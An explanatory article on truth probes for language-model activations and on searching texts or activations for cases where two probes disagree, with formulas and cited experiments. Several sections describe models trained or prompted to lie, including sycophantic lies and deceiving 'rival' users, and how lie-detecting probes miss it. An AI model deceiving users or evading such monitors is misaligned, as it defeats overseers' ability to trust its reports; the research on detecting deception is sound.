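# Searching hidden activations versus searching text for cases where truth probes disagree

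## What does it mean for two truth probes to disagree, and where can one look?

A truth probe is a simple classifier that takes a language model's internal state as it processes a statement and returns "true" or "false". Researchers build these probes because a model's written answers are an unreliable guide to what it has learned about the world. A model that imitates human text picks up human misconceptions, and a model trained on ratings of its answers may learn to produce whatever looks right to the raters. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on a system's behaviour is certain to produce an honest system, even if all the training feedback is correct. A system that predicts the raters' verdict earns the same reward as one that reports its own best estimate. Probes use the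 model's internal state, so the theorem does not cover them, but they have a closely related problem.

Several truth probes can fit all the available labelled statements and still measure different things. Telling them apart requires a split, which is a case that one probe classifies as true and another as false. One can look for a split among texts (input search) or adjust the model's internal state directly until the probes disagree (activation search). Activation search is easier, but it may end at a state that no text produces, and then it is unclear what the disagreement means. No published experiment seems to have run both searches on the same pair of truth probes, so much of the relevant evidence comes from related problems.

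### Activations and linear probes

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from the vectors and adds it to them. Part of this computation, called attention, carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the vector at the last word of a sentence can reflect the whole sentence. The running total at each position, called the residual stream, is the sum of the original token vector and the output of every layer so far, as Elhage, Nanda and colleagues explain in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021).

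An activation is the vector at one layer and one token position. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists 36 layers for gpt-oss-120b, with 2,880 numbers in each residual-stream vector and a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens. A ten-token statement therefore produces 360 activations in that model. Whoever trains a probe has to choose which layer and position to read, and usually chooses the last token.

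The usual probe is linear. It multiplies each number in the activation h by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant:

s(h) = w·h + b

The result is the probe score, which is positive for "true" and negative for "false". The probe splits the space of activations with a flat boundary, and the score divided by the length of w is the signed distance of h from that boundary. A standard method such as logistic regression fits the weights to labelled statements so that the true ones fall on one side and the false ones on the other.

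That procedure doesn't guarantee that the weights pick out truth. For example, a model's activations might have only two coordinates, the first tracking whether a statement is true and the second tracking whether most people would say it is. Probe A reads only the first coordinate and probe B only the second. "Paris is in France" has coordinates (2, 2) and "Cats are reptiles" has (−2, −2), so the probes agree on both, and they would agree on other statements where truth and popular belief match. "Bats are blind" is false but widely believed, and its coordinates are (−1.5, 1.2). Probe A scores it −1.5 and returns "false", while probe B scores it 1.2 and returns "true".

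One correct label on this item is enough to reject B as a truth probe, but a labeller who shares the misconception would reject A instead.

### Why dropping the labels does not help

If human labels carry human errors, one might try to find truth without them. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced the best-known method of this kind, contrast-consistent search (CCS). It takes a yes-no question such as "Are cats mammals?" and makes two texts from it, one ending in "Yes" and one in "No". It records the activation for each and subtracts the average "Yes" activation from the first and the average "No" activation from the second, so that the final word itself does not dominate. A linear probe then turns each activation into a probability, p⁺ for the "Yes" text and p⁻ for the "No" text, by squashing its score into the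 range from 0 to 1. Training minimises the sum of two penalties:

consistency: [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²

confidence: min{p⁺, p⁻}²

The consistency penalty pushes the probabilities of a statement and its negation to add up to one. The confidence penalty keeps the probe from meeting that condition by answering 0.5 to everything. Neither penalty determines which of the two resulting groups is the true one, and Burns and colleagues scored each probe under whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy. Scored this way, CCS averaged 71.2% over ten datasets, against 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for a probe trained on labels.

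However, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes-or-no property of the questions passes this test perfectly, whether or not it has anything to do with truth. If a property equals 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, a classifier can set p⁺ to that value and p⁻ to one minus it. The consistency penalty is then zero because the two probabilities sum to one, and the confidence penalty is zero because one of them is always zero. The proof shows that such a classifier exists, but not that a linear probe can express it or that training would find it, so they also ran experiments. When they added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews, many CCS runs sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word, while accuracy on the reviews themselves fell to chance. When the prompt included the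 opinion of a character named Alice, the probes tracked Alice's opinion.

A probe can learn to detect the final "Yes" or "No" instead of truth. If both groups of activations are centered using one shared average rather than separate averages, the probe can return "true" for every "Yes" text and "false" for every "No" text. Its answers are then consistent and confident but unrelated to truth. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) reports that this solution reaches a loss of about 0.0001, compared with about 0.01 for probes that do track truth, so choosing the run with the lowest loss selects the wrong probe.

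Newer label-free methods have the same problem. One of them searches for a set of labels that the model can predict from one another. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) shows that it does no better than random guessing when the wanted concept is an arbitrary preference for poems that mention the sun. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a range of methods on political statements with two sets of labels, one for factual correctness and one for political leaning. Even when the prompt asked about correctness, every method except one family of ensembles matched the political labels better. These methods find whatever stands out most in the activations, which is not always truth.

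### A shortlist and a few good labels

A more modest use of such methods is to generate candidate features. Suppose a model represents only a few truth-like features, such as its own best estimate, what a typical person would say and what some character in the text believes. One could find a feature that passes the consistency test, then look for another that passes it and is uncorrelated with the first, and continue until no new ones are found. Assuming the right feature is on the resulting list, trusted labels would be needed only to choose it. If each label rules out half of the remaining candidates, one label is enough to choose between two candidates, and ten are enough to choose among 1,024.

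In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) describe a similar scheme for ordinary classifiers. Their running example is a set of photographs in which every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. A classifier that uses the animal and one that uses the background both get a perfect score, but they disagree on a picture of a cow in the desert. Lee, Yao and Finn train several classifiers to fit the labelled data while making their predictions on unlabelled data statistically independent. Forcing opposite predictions would not work, because a classifier and its exact reverse rely on the same feature. They then obtain labels for the items where the classifiers differ most. In some experiments one label was enough. Where the misleading feature matched the labels perfectly, their method did better with four labels from the new setting than two fine-tuning methods did with 128.

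It is less clear how well this carries over to truth probes. Canavan and colleagues weighted up to 256 candidate probes by their performance on an easy labelled task (comparing the sizes of numbers) and got only partial improvements. One plausible reason is that rival candidates tend to agree on easy items.

No amount of unlabelled data can show which of two disagreeing probes is right. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) constructs two worlds with identical unlabelled data in which opposite choices between two supervisors are correct. Any procedure without some trusted labels chooses wrongly at least half the time in one of those worlds. The result is about weaker models supervising the training of a stronger one, so it applies to probes only by analogy, but the obstacle seems the same. The labels have to come from a source other than the probes, and they are most useful on inputs where the probes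 disagree.

### The two searches as optimisation problems

Both searches pursue the same goal. Let s_A and s_B be the scores of two probes that read the same layer and token position, each divided by the length of its weight vector so that the two are on a common scale. An activation h is a split when s_A(h) and s_B(h) have opposite signs. A search needs a number to push upwards, and a convenient one is

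m(h) = min{s_A(h), −s_B(h)}

This is positive exactly when A returns "true" and B returns "false", and its size is the margin of the less decisive probe. Swapping A and B covers the opposite case. In the bats example, the swapped version is positive, at 1.2.

Now let S be the set of all token sequences up to the model's maximum length, a notation that follows Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*. Let F(x) be the activation that the unedited model produces, at the chosen layer and position, for a text x in S. With d numbers in each activation, the two problems are:

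- **Input search:** maximise m(F(x)) over texts x in S.
- **Activation search:** maximise m(h) over all vectors h with d coordinates.

Every text yields a vector, so the largest disagreement over all vectors is at least as large as the largest over texts. It may be larger, because some vectors may not come from any text. Vectors also vary continuously, so an optimiser can adjust them in small steps, whereas a token can only be swapped for another vocabulary item.

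Vision researchers have optimised inputs in this way. *Controversial stimuli* (2019) describes starting from an image of random noise and gradually changing it until two object-recognition models classify it differently. People then name what they see in the image. Because the models disagree, each person's answer counts against at least one of them. A split text about bats can be used in the same way, because a person can check whether bats are blind. A split vector gives a person no statement to label unless someone finds a corresponding text.

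### Reachable and natural activations

An activation h is reachable if some text x in S produces it, that is, if h = F(x). The text can be any string of tokens. With the vocabulary of OpenAI's model, there are about 3 × 10²⁶ strings of just five tokens, nearly all of them gibberish, and each produces a reachable activation. Still, the number of texts up to any given length is finite, while the possible vectors form a continuum. Mishra and colleagues picture the reachable activations as isolated points with holes between them.

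Natural activations are the ones that ordinary text produces. They form a much smaller set than reachable activations, and its boundary is less clear because people can differ over what counts as ordinary. Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023) illustrate the difference in *Unnatural language processing*. They used an automatic method to find prompts that make a model name the continent a place belongs to. One such prompt consists of the place name followed by "Antarctica = sequelsStationrough", which the model then continues. It outperforms sensible wordings such as "belongs to the continent of". Its activations are reachable by definition because the string consists of real tokens, but the models process strings like this differently from human prompts. The internal units that prompts activate overlapped more within a kind of prompt (scores of 33 to 66 on a 100-point scale) than between kinds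 (13 to 26). A simple linear classifier could distinguish the kinds from activation patterns at any layer.

They also tested prompts made of soft tokens, which are input vectors optimised freely, without having to match any vocabulary item. On the larger model, these reached 58% accuracy, compared with 46% for the nonsense strings and 29% for human prompts. The resulting activations may not even be reachable, because there may be no text that produces them.

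*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) traced what a model's layers do to activations along simple curves. It found that natural activations sit in distinct basins, which are regions that the layers pull nearby states towards, and that this distinguishes them geometrically from synthetic activations with a similar distribution. An activation search that keeps its vectors close to the usual statistics may therefore still find activations that ordinary text does not produce.

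## How are texts found on which truth probes disagree?

The simplest method is to run two probes over existing statements and keep those on which they disagree. Researchers can also write texts for which two interpretations of a probe predict different outputs, or use an optimiser to choose the tokens. Each method takes more work than the one before and can produce texts less like the probes' training data.

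### Scoring existing statements

Published studies rarely list the individual texts on which probes disagree. They usually report how well a probe trained on one dataset does on another, measured by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen true statement higher than a randomly chosen false one. It is 1 for a perfect ranking, 0.5 for guessing and 0 for an exactly reversed ranking.

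AUROC gives a rough idea of how common splits are. Suppose half the statements in a dataset are true, probe A classifies all of them correctly, and probe B's answers are unrelated to truth. B is then wrong on about half the statements, whatever its threshold, and each of its errors is a split.

*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) compares probes across seven question-answering datasets covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and arithmetic. The probes predicted whether a model's own answer was correct, using the activation at the end of the answer. Probes for similar tasks, such as two sets of general-knowledge questions, worked on each other's data, but most other combinations did substantially worse. The paper also compares the probes' weight vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the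 same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. In Qwen 2.5 7B, most pairs had a similarity below 0.5. When a penalty forced the probes to use few coordinates, most pairs shared less than 15% of them.

"Orthogonal" overstates the angle between some of these pairs, since a cosine of 0.5 means an angle of 60 degrees. If the activations formed a round cloud centred on both probes' boundaries, two probes at that angle would disagree on a third of them. However, real activations vary a lot in a few directions and very little in most others. Two probes with quite different weights may therefore hardly ever disagree, if the weights differ only along directions in which the activations vary little.

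Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, corrected for this by bringing in Σ, the covariance matrix of the test activations:

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_AᵀΣw_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A · w_BᵀΣw_B)

The correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data predicted almost perfectly how well a probe would transfer from one dataset to another (R² = 0.98, against 0.56 for the ordinary cosine). It can also be used to estimate how often the probes will disagree. If the scores follow a joint bell curve centred on both thresholds and have correlation ρ, the probes disagree on a fraction arccos(ρ)/π of the data, which is about 14% for ρ = 0.9 and 33% for ρ = 0.5. This estimate requires no labels, but it is only a rough guide because true and false statements often form two clusters instead of one bell curve.

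Ying and colleagues trained their probes on Llama 3.3 70B with five kinds of statement: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds, and descriptions of ethical or unethical behaviour. A probe trained on any one of these worked well on the other four. They then tested the probes on two kinds of lying. To collect sycophantic lies, they asked the model science and mathematics questions, repeated them with a note from a supposed expert favouring a particular answer, and kept the cases where the model switched to that answer. For the other kind, they placed true and false statements after the instruction "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world", and counted the true statements as lies because the user had asked for false ones.

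Probes trained on the five ordinary kinds scored about 0.55 on both tests, close to chance. A probe trained on the "dishonest person" data scored about 0.28 on ordinary statements. The labels explain at least part of this below-chance score, since a probe that has learned to flag true statements as lies should do the same with ordinary facts.

A single probe trained on all the datasets did well on every one. This probe and one trained only on empirical facts are a suitable pair for the search, because both do well on ordinary statements but should disagree on roughly half of the sycophancy examples. Azizian and colleagues had less success with mixtures of tasks, but they trained on every task except the one they tested. A direction that works on every task can exist even if training on some of the tasks doesn't find it.

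### The same answer under a different prompt

Probes can also disagree when the statement stays the same and the text around it changes. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight probes from earlier work and an adapted version of one of them. They built a dataset of 8,916 responses from three models. Each model answered factual questions once as a helpful assistant and once as one of 15 characters whose beliefs contradict the facts. For example, a "dogmatic Ptolemaic astronomer" has to say whether the Earth travels around the Sun.

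In this form, all the true answers follow the assistant prompt and all the false ones follow a character prompt, so a probe can score well by detecting the prompt. A second version avoids this by putting both answers after the character prompt. In three other tests, truth conflicts with something that usually accompanies it: the probability the model assigns to the answer, what the character believes, or whether the answer follows an instruction. A typical item in the instruction test is a request for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", breaks the formatting rule, and the wrong answer, "[11]", follows it.

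The table gives AUROCs from von Klinski and colleagues for five of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B. The last row is for a new probe they trained.

| Training data | Each answer after its own prompt | Both answers after the character prompt | Correct answer breaks an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false facts in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Truthful and dishonest replies to identical prompts | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
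| Role-played honesty and deception | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| The model's reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Facts, plus questions with an instruction to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The second and fourth probes score almost the same in the first column, at 0.906 and 0.901, so comparing them only on the original data would give little reason to prefer either. When both answers follow the character prompt, one stays at 0.901 and the other falls to 0.328, so they rank many of the same answers in opposite ways.

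The instruction test is even harder for the earlier probes. All but one scored below 0.5, and the exception ranked answers largely backwards when each followed its own prompt. The likely reason for the low scores is that honest answers in the training data usually also followed instructions. The new probe avoids this problem because its training data include questions where the model was told to give the wrong answer. It scored 1.000 on all three tests, which the paper acknowledges is unsurprising because the training data were chosen to break exactly these associations. Its score of 0.976 under the character prompts is better evidence that the change helped. There are probably other confounders, though, because on Gemma 4 31B the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three tests but scored only 0.171 when both answers followed the character prompt.

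### Two labels that agree in training and differ elsewhere

In these tests, someone who suspects that a probe measures obedience instead of truth writes texts on which the two differ. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, worked out the logic of such tests with a simple game. The system prompt gives the value of a secret bit, for instance that an access flag is set to 1. The user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the value. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers with one of two letters, and a code in the prompt sets which letter stands for 0 and which for 1. The code is redrawn on every trial so that a probe can't succeed just by detecting which letter comes next.

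A researcher who wants a truth probe might train it on ally trials, since the model is honest there. But on ally trials the true bit and the answer that the game prescribes are always the same. Training a probe to find the truth and training one to find the prescribed answer are then the same calculation on the same labels, and they produce the same weights. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. On rival trials the two labels are always opposite. Swapping the labels turns every correctly ordered pair of trials into a wrongly ordered one, so for this single probe

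AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUROC for the truth

on rival trials. A probe that scores near zero for truth is therefore an excellent probe for the prescribed answer.

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B by reinforcement learning until it gave a false answer on every rival trial in the evaluation. A probe fitted on ally trials, using last-layer activations from just before the answer, then scored 0.006 for truth on rival trials, averaged over three training runs. A probe fitted on ally and rival trials together scored 1.000 on the same activations in all three runs, so the truth could still be recovered linearly.

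The second probe was fitted to get ally trials right as well, so it isn't just the first with its sign reversed. In four of the reward-trained models, the cosine between the two weight vectors at the last layer was between 0.53 and 0.59, which is fairly similar by the standards of Azizian and colleagues' datasets. The probes still rank the truth in opposite orders on rival trials, so overall similarity can be fairly high even when two probes disagree completely on one class of texts.

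Aliasing does not always make a probe learn the wrong label. Two other models learned to give rivals the same answer on every trial, regardless of the bit, and the probes fitted on their ally trials scored 0.815 and 0.969 for truth. Which label a probe learns depends on some other property of the activations, because the labels themselves do not determine it.

A second experiment produced disagreements between probes without any reinforcement learning. Jayabahu wrote 15 versions of the instruction to deceive rivals and gave them to the same Llama-3.1-8B model. Jayabahu fitted one probe on ally trials under a reference version and kept it fixed, then fitted a new probe for each of the other 14 versions on that version's own ally trials. Under one version, the fixed probe and the new one both classified every held-out ally trial correctly, but on the same rival trials the fixed probe scored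 0.986 for truth and the new one 0.080. Further validation on ally trials of that kind would probably not have revealed the difference.

One limit of these results is that the probe fitted on both kinds of trial had about 700 examples, including labelled rival trials, while the other probe had about 350. Someone monitoring a model that has not yet been caught deceiving anyone may not have such labels. A more serious limit is that the secret bit appears in the prompt, so the successful probe could be reading a retained copy of it. In the main experiment, that probe was already perfect by layer 4.

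To test this, Jayabahu wrote a version in which the model has to infer the bit, for example by comparing the lengths of two queues. In a Gemma model instructed to deceive, the probe fitted on both kinds of trial stayed at chance through layer 16 and later rose to 1.000, which is hard to explain as copying. But no model deceived reliably in this version, so it does not reproduce the main result. A probe fitted on the game where the bit is stated, then applied unchanged to the version where it is inferred, scored as low as 0.282. Its win on the designed contrast therefore showed that it was better than its rival in the original game, but not that it was a general truth probe.

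Designed contrasts also require someone to guess the rival interpretation beforehand. If two probes differ in a way nobody has thought of, there is no obvious text to write.

### Letting the probes guide the search

An optimiser needs only the two probes' scores, so it can find texts on which they disagree without a theory of how the probes differ or truth labels during the search. *Controversial stimuli* contrasts this with the usual search for inputs that fool a single classifier. That search requires the right answer for each input, and in practice it relies on an assumption such as "a tiny change to a picture doesn't change what it shows". A search for disagreement needs no such assumption and can make large changes, since people have to judge only the finished examples.

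Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments*, applied the idea to sentences. They compared nine language models by checking which of two eight-word sentences each model assigned the higher probability, and asked 100 native English speakers which sentence was more probable. The models mostly agreed on randomly paired sentences from Reddit, and none predicted people's choices significantly better than another. Their accuracy differed widely on Reddit pairs chosen because two models ranked the sentences in opposite orders. The researchers also made new sentences by replacing words one at a time, lowering a sentence's probability under one model while keeping it at least as probable as the original under another. These sentences separated the models even further, and the weakest models predicted people's choices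 worse than chance.

For truth probes, the quantity to maximise is the margin m(F(x)) defined earlier, which is the smaller of s_A and −s_B for the text's activation. It may seem simpler to maximise the difference s_A − s_B, but that can grow without producing a split. If A scores 5 and B scores 0.3, the difference is 4.7 and both probes still say "true". The minimum in this case is −0.3, and it rises only if B's score falls. A drawback of the minimum is that it responds to only one probe at a time. *Controversial stimuli* uses a smooth substitute, which for two probes has the form

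−(1/α) log(e^(−α·s_A) + e^(α·s_B))

It approaches the minimum as α grows, while smaller values let both probes influence each step.

### Gradient-guided token swaps

The remaining difficulty is changing a text so that this number rises. Tokens can only be swapped whole, and trying every replacement takes a lot of compute. With a vocabulary the size of gpt-oss-120b's, a 12-token text has about 2.4 million possible single-token changes.

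Gradients make it possible to estimate the effect of all these swaps at once. Let g_i be the gradient of the objective with respect to the input vector at position i, that is, how fast the objective changes as each number in that vector changes. If the token now at that position has input vector E_u and a possible replacement has E_v, the estimated gain from the swap is

g_i · (E_v − E_u)

The estimate treats the model as if it were linear between the two tokens, which it isn't, so the search uses it only to make a shortlist:

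1. Run the current text through the model, compute the objective, and work backwards through the layers to obtain g_i for every position.
2. At each position, shortlist the replacements with the largest estimated gains.
3. Create a batch of new texts, each with one token swapped for a random member of its shortlist.
4. Run the new texts through the model, keep the one with the highest actual score, and start again from there.

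Researchers use this procedure for feature visualisation, which means finding inputs that strongly activate some part of a network in order to learn what it responds to. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, observe that a search for activation alone produces gibberish, because sensible language is a very small part of the space of token sequences. They therefore subtract a fluency penalty. Applied to truth probes, the objective becomes

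J(x) = m(F(x)) − λ·C(x)

where C(x), the cross-entropy, is the average of −log P(token | earlier tokens) over the text. It is low when a language model finds each token predictable. The weight λ determines how much disagreement the search will give up for more ordinary text.

The right λ is hard to know in advance, so Thompson and colleagues' method, evolutionary prompt optimisation (EPO), tries several together. It keeps eight texts, with values of λ from 0.1 to 10. In each round, EPO makes 32 variants of each text using the swaps described above, then keeps the highest-scoring text in the whole pool for each value of λ. The output is a Pareto frontier, a set of texts in which gaining activation means losing fluency, and vice versa. When Thompson and colleagues searched for texts after which Pythia-12B would predict the word "dog", one end of the frontier held "animaux can range from those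 that can quickly startle a". A string near the other end began "canine reading Bh triv" and was hundreds of times less predictable per token to the model.

None of these searches targeted a pair of truth probes, but one comes close. Thompson and colleagues picked 50 random directions in the residual stream at each of seven layers and searched for texts whose activations pointed along them. A linear probe's score also measures how far an activation points along a direction. With no limit on fluency, EPO found texts that matched the directions better than the best match in 100 million tokens of ordinary text, but the ordinary text did slightly better when they restricted EPO's output to reasonably fluent texts.

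This suggests that a search for readable splits should start by scanning a large corpus. One scan can be used for many pairs of probes, whereas each optimisation run (about 200 seconds on one graphics processor in this case) covers only one pair. Optimisation is more useful when the splits are rare or somewhat unlike existing text. EPO, for instance, revealed that a neuron that responds to "for example" also responds to the misspelling "exmaple".

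### Local optima and noisy gradients

A swap-based search can get stuck at a text that no single swap improves, even though much better texts exist. Thompson and colleagues ran EPO 60 times on the same neuron from different random starting texts, and the highest activation it reached ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. Two-token words are a typical cause. Replacing only one token produces a non-word and ruins the fluency, so the search never reaches the sensible word that replacing both would produce. To help the search escape, EPO discards all but one of its texts every 30 rounds and rebuilds from the one that remains.

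Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2025), in *ADAPT*, examined these problems more closely and proposed a successor. They tested it on 486 directions in Gemma 2 2B from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to break activations down into features that are each active on few inputs. ADAPT starts with several groups of short texts rather than random text. It extends them with tokens to which the model assigns high probability and keeps the most promising texts in each group. It then combines gradient-guided swaps with replacements drawn from the model's predictions, keeping the groups separate so that one early success doesn't crowd out the other candidates. It reached a higher activation than plain gradient-guided swapping on 70.4% of the directions, and than EPO on 78.6%. The comparison slightly disadvantages EPO, which also optimizes for fluency, because the score counts only activation.

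The same experiments show that the gradient estimate is rough. Within the shortlist, the swaps that improved a text were spread almost evenly from the highest-ranked tokens to the lowest, although the highest-ranked ones accounted for more than their share of the large improvements. The results also depended heavily on chance, since runs that began from the same text typically ended with activations that differed by a fifth of the highest value found in ordinary text. A failed search for a split is therefore only weak evidence that the two probes agree everywhere, because another start might have succeeded.

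Finding a text that meets two conditions at once is also harder. Cardoso and colleagues tried to activate two features with one text, using an objective that rewards balance between them. This worked for some pairs. For example, ADAPT produced a text containing "Stark magnet" for a feature about Marvel films and another about magnets. For other pairs, the patterns were incompatible at a single position, and no text did well. A search for text that splits two truth probes could fail for the same reason if their scores are highly correlated on all text. Still, finding a split is easier than finding a text that reproduces a particular activation, because only the signs of the two scores have to differ.

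### Splits that mean nothing

A text on which truth probes disagree can still be useless. In the digit experiments in *Controversial stimuli*, the images that two ordinary classifiers disagreed on usually looked meaningless to people. One classifier confidently detected a 3 and the other a 7, and human judgements supported neither. This happened even with a classifier trained on many non-digit images. Recognisable digits appeared mostly when one of the models had learned what each digit looks like, not just how to tell the digits apart. Truth probes learn only to tell two classes apart, so the texts they disagree on should often be meaningless too.

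A string such as "canine reading Bh triv" is neither true nor false. If probe A labels it "true" and probe B labels it "false", they are different functions, but there is no correct label to judge either probe against. The example therefore can't help us choose a truth probe, even though its activation is reachable because real tokens produce it.

Optimised texts also put the model in an unusual state, as Kervadec and colleagues found with their nonsense prompts. *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (2025) reports the same of other optimised prompts, which consist largely of tokens that are rare in ordinary text. The truth signal seems to weaken in such conditions. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025), Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues altered true and false statements by adding typos, changing the word order or translating them, then trained new probes on the altered versions.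 The less predictable the statements became, the worse the probes separated true from false. Because the probes were new, the researchers attribute the decline to the model's representations, not to old probes failing to transfer. When an optimiser drifts towards improbable text, the probes' scores therefore depend less on truth and more on incidental differences between the probes.

Two truth probes can disagree even on a readable, sensible sentence purely because of its phrasing, if one of them is sensitive to wording. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026), a direction detected dishonesty almost perfectly on one set of questions, with an AUROC of at least 0.9997. Its AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59 when the questions were reworded without changing their meaning.

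Cardoso and colleagues found that adding the fluency penalty to plain token swapping lowered the activations and did not make the results easier for human raters to interpret. However, their targets mostly responded to a definite pattern, so a strong activation usually meant that the search had found something recognisable. A disagreement between two truth probes may not have such a pattern behind it, so the penalty may be more useful there.

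Predictable text doesn't always make sense. Golan and colleagues found that the language model RoBERTa rated "Why people who only give themselves to others" as more probable than "However they will still compare you to others". All ten people who saw the pair chose the second sentence. A fluent question or command would also avoid the penalty on unpredictable text, even though it is neither true nor false. The search can be restricted to complete factual statements, for example by letting it change only the subject and the property in a fixed sentence pattern. This rules out most of the gibberish, but it also rules out disagreements between probes that depend on a different kind of sentence.

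One can also reword each statement on which the probes disagree in several ways and run both probes again. If the disagreement disappears, it was probably caused by the wording. Otherwise, a person can look up whether the statement is true, which shows which probe got it wrong.

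## How does searching activations differ, and why does it nearly always find a disagreement?

If both probes are linear and read the layer that the search edits, the search doesn't need an optimiser, because a short formula gives an activation on which they disagree. The formula uses only the probes' weights, so learning about the model requires restricting the search, for example by limiting how far activations can be from natural ones or by editing an earlier layer.

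### The shortest edit that separates two probes

If a single probe's weight vector u has length 1, its score is the signed distance from its boundary, so an activation with a score of 2 has to move at least 2 units before the probe's answer changes. The shortest route to the boundary is along u, which *Genesis Steering* (2026) proves with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. A move of length t in direction q changes the score by t(u·q), and u·q is largest when q points the same way as u.

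With two probes, the edit has to meet two conditions. Let u_A and u_B be the weight vectors, both of length 1, and let c be their cosine similarity. Suppose both probes give an activation a score of 2, and we want to bring A's score down to −2 without changing B's. The edit δ must satisfy

u_A·δ = −4 and u_B·δ = 0

Any part of δ at right angles to both weight vectors adds length without changing either score, so the shortest edit is a combination of u_A and u_B. Solving for the two coefficients gives

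δ = −4(u_A − c·u_B)/(1 − c²)

‖δ‖ = 4/√(1 − c²)

The edit takes A's weight vector, removes the part that would also change B's score, and scales up the rest. For perpendicular probes (c = 0), the edit has length 4, the same length needed to flip A by that much without having to keep B's score fixed. The length grows to about 9.2 at c = 0.9 and about 28 at c = 0.99.

The edit gets longer as the probes become more alike, but it exists for every c below 1. At c = 1 the two scores always change by the same amount, so the probes can differ only in their thresholds and disagree only in the slab between their boundaries. Probes from separate training runs will practically never be exactly parallel, so some activation will almost always make them disagree, by as wide a margin as one likes. The same is true of two random vectors, so the existence of such an activation is not evidence about the model.

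A weak disagreement takes an even shorter move. If A's score only has to fall just below zero, the search can move the activation slightly more than 2 units along u_A without constraining B's score. B's score falls by c times that distance, to about 2 − 2c, which is still positive (about 0.2 at c = 0.9). Making two similar probes disagree slightly therefore takes no longer a move than flipping one of them. The extra length is needed only to keep B's answer decisive.

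There are also many possible edits. Each activation in gpt-oss-120b has 2,880 numbers, so fixing two scores leaves 2,878 dimensions in which the activation can vary. The search can use these dimensions to look for a less unusual activation, but length is a poor measure of how unusual an activation is.

### Distance in natural variation

A step's length doesn't reflect how much more activations vary in some directions than in others. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, x with a standard deviation of 10 across ordinary texts and y with a standard deviation of 0.1. Probe A computes (x + y)/√2 and probe B computes (x − y)/√2. The weight vectors are perpendicular, so by the formula above these probes are as easy to separate as any pair can be. But on ordinary text x varies so much more than y that the scores have a correlation of 0.9998. If both coordinates follow bell curves centred on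 zero, the probes disagree on only about 0.6% of texts. Moving y from 0 to 1 is a short step that separates the probes, but it is ten standard deviations of y, and practically no text produces it.

Real truth probes seem to be in a similar position. Ying and colleagues found that the ordinary cosine similarity was near zero for most pairs of their truth datasets, including some with excellent transfer and some with poor transfer. Among these pairs, a probe trained on definitions scored an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical facts, while one trained on sycophantic lies scored 0.60 on definitions. The shortest edit for a score change of 4 would be close to 4 units long in both cases, so its length can't distinguish probes that nearly always agree on text from probes that often disagree. This is because almost all the variation lies in fewer than 200 effective dimensions out of 8,192, while the cosine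 counts every dimension equally.

A better measure is the number of standard deviations between the split and an average activation. Let z_A and z_B be the two scores, shifted and rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on ordinary text. Assume that each probe's threshold is at its mean score, and that the scores follow a joint bell curve with correlation ρ. Their difference then has variance 2 − 2ρ, and it varies independently of their sum. At a split where z_A = a and z_B = −a, the sum is 0 and the difference is 2a. The distance from the centre is therefore

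2a/√(2 − 2ρ) = √(2a²/(1 − ρ))

standard deviations. Statisticians call this the Mahalanobis distance. For a = 2 it is 2.8 when the scores are uncorrelated and 12.6 when ρ = 0.95. Agreement is much cheaper for correlated probes: the point where both scores equal 2 is only 2.0 standard deviations out at ρ = 0.95. About 2% of a two-dimensional bell curve lies beyond 2.8 standard deviations, and about 2 × 10⁻³⁵ of it lies beyond 12.6.

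This distance is a minimum. Of all the activations with the required pair of scores, the nearest lies exactly this far from the average activation, and the rest lie farther away. Let W be the matrix with the two weight vectors as its rows, Σ the covariance matrix of natural activations and t the required pair of score changes. The edit that leads from the average activation to the nearest such point is

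δ = ΣWᵀ(WΣWᵀ)⁻¹t

Replacing Σ with the identity matrix assumes equal variation in all directions and gives the shortest edit again. A search that uses Σ produces the same disagreement with a less unusual activation.

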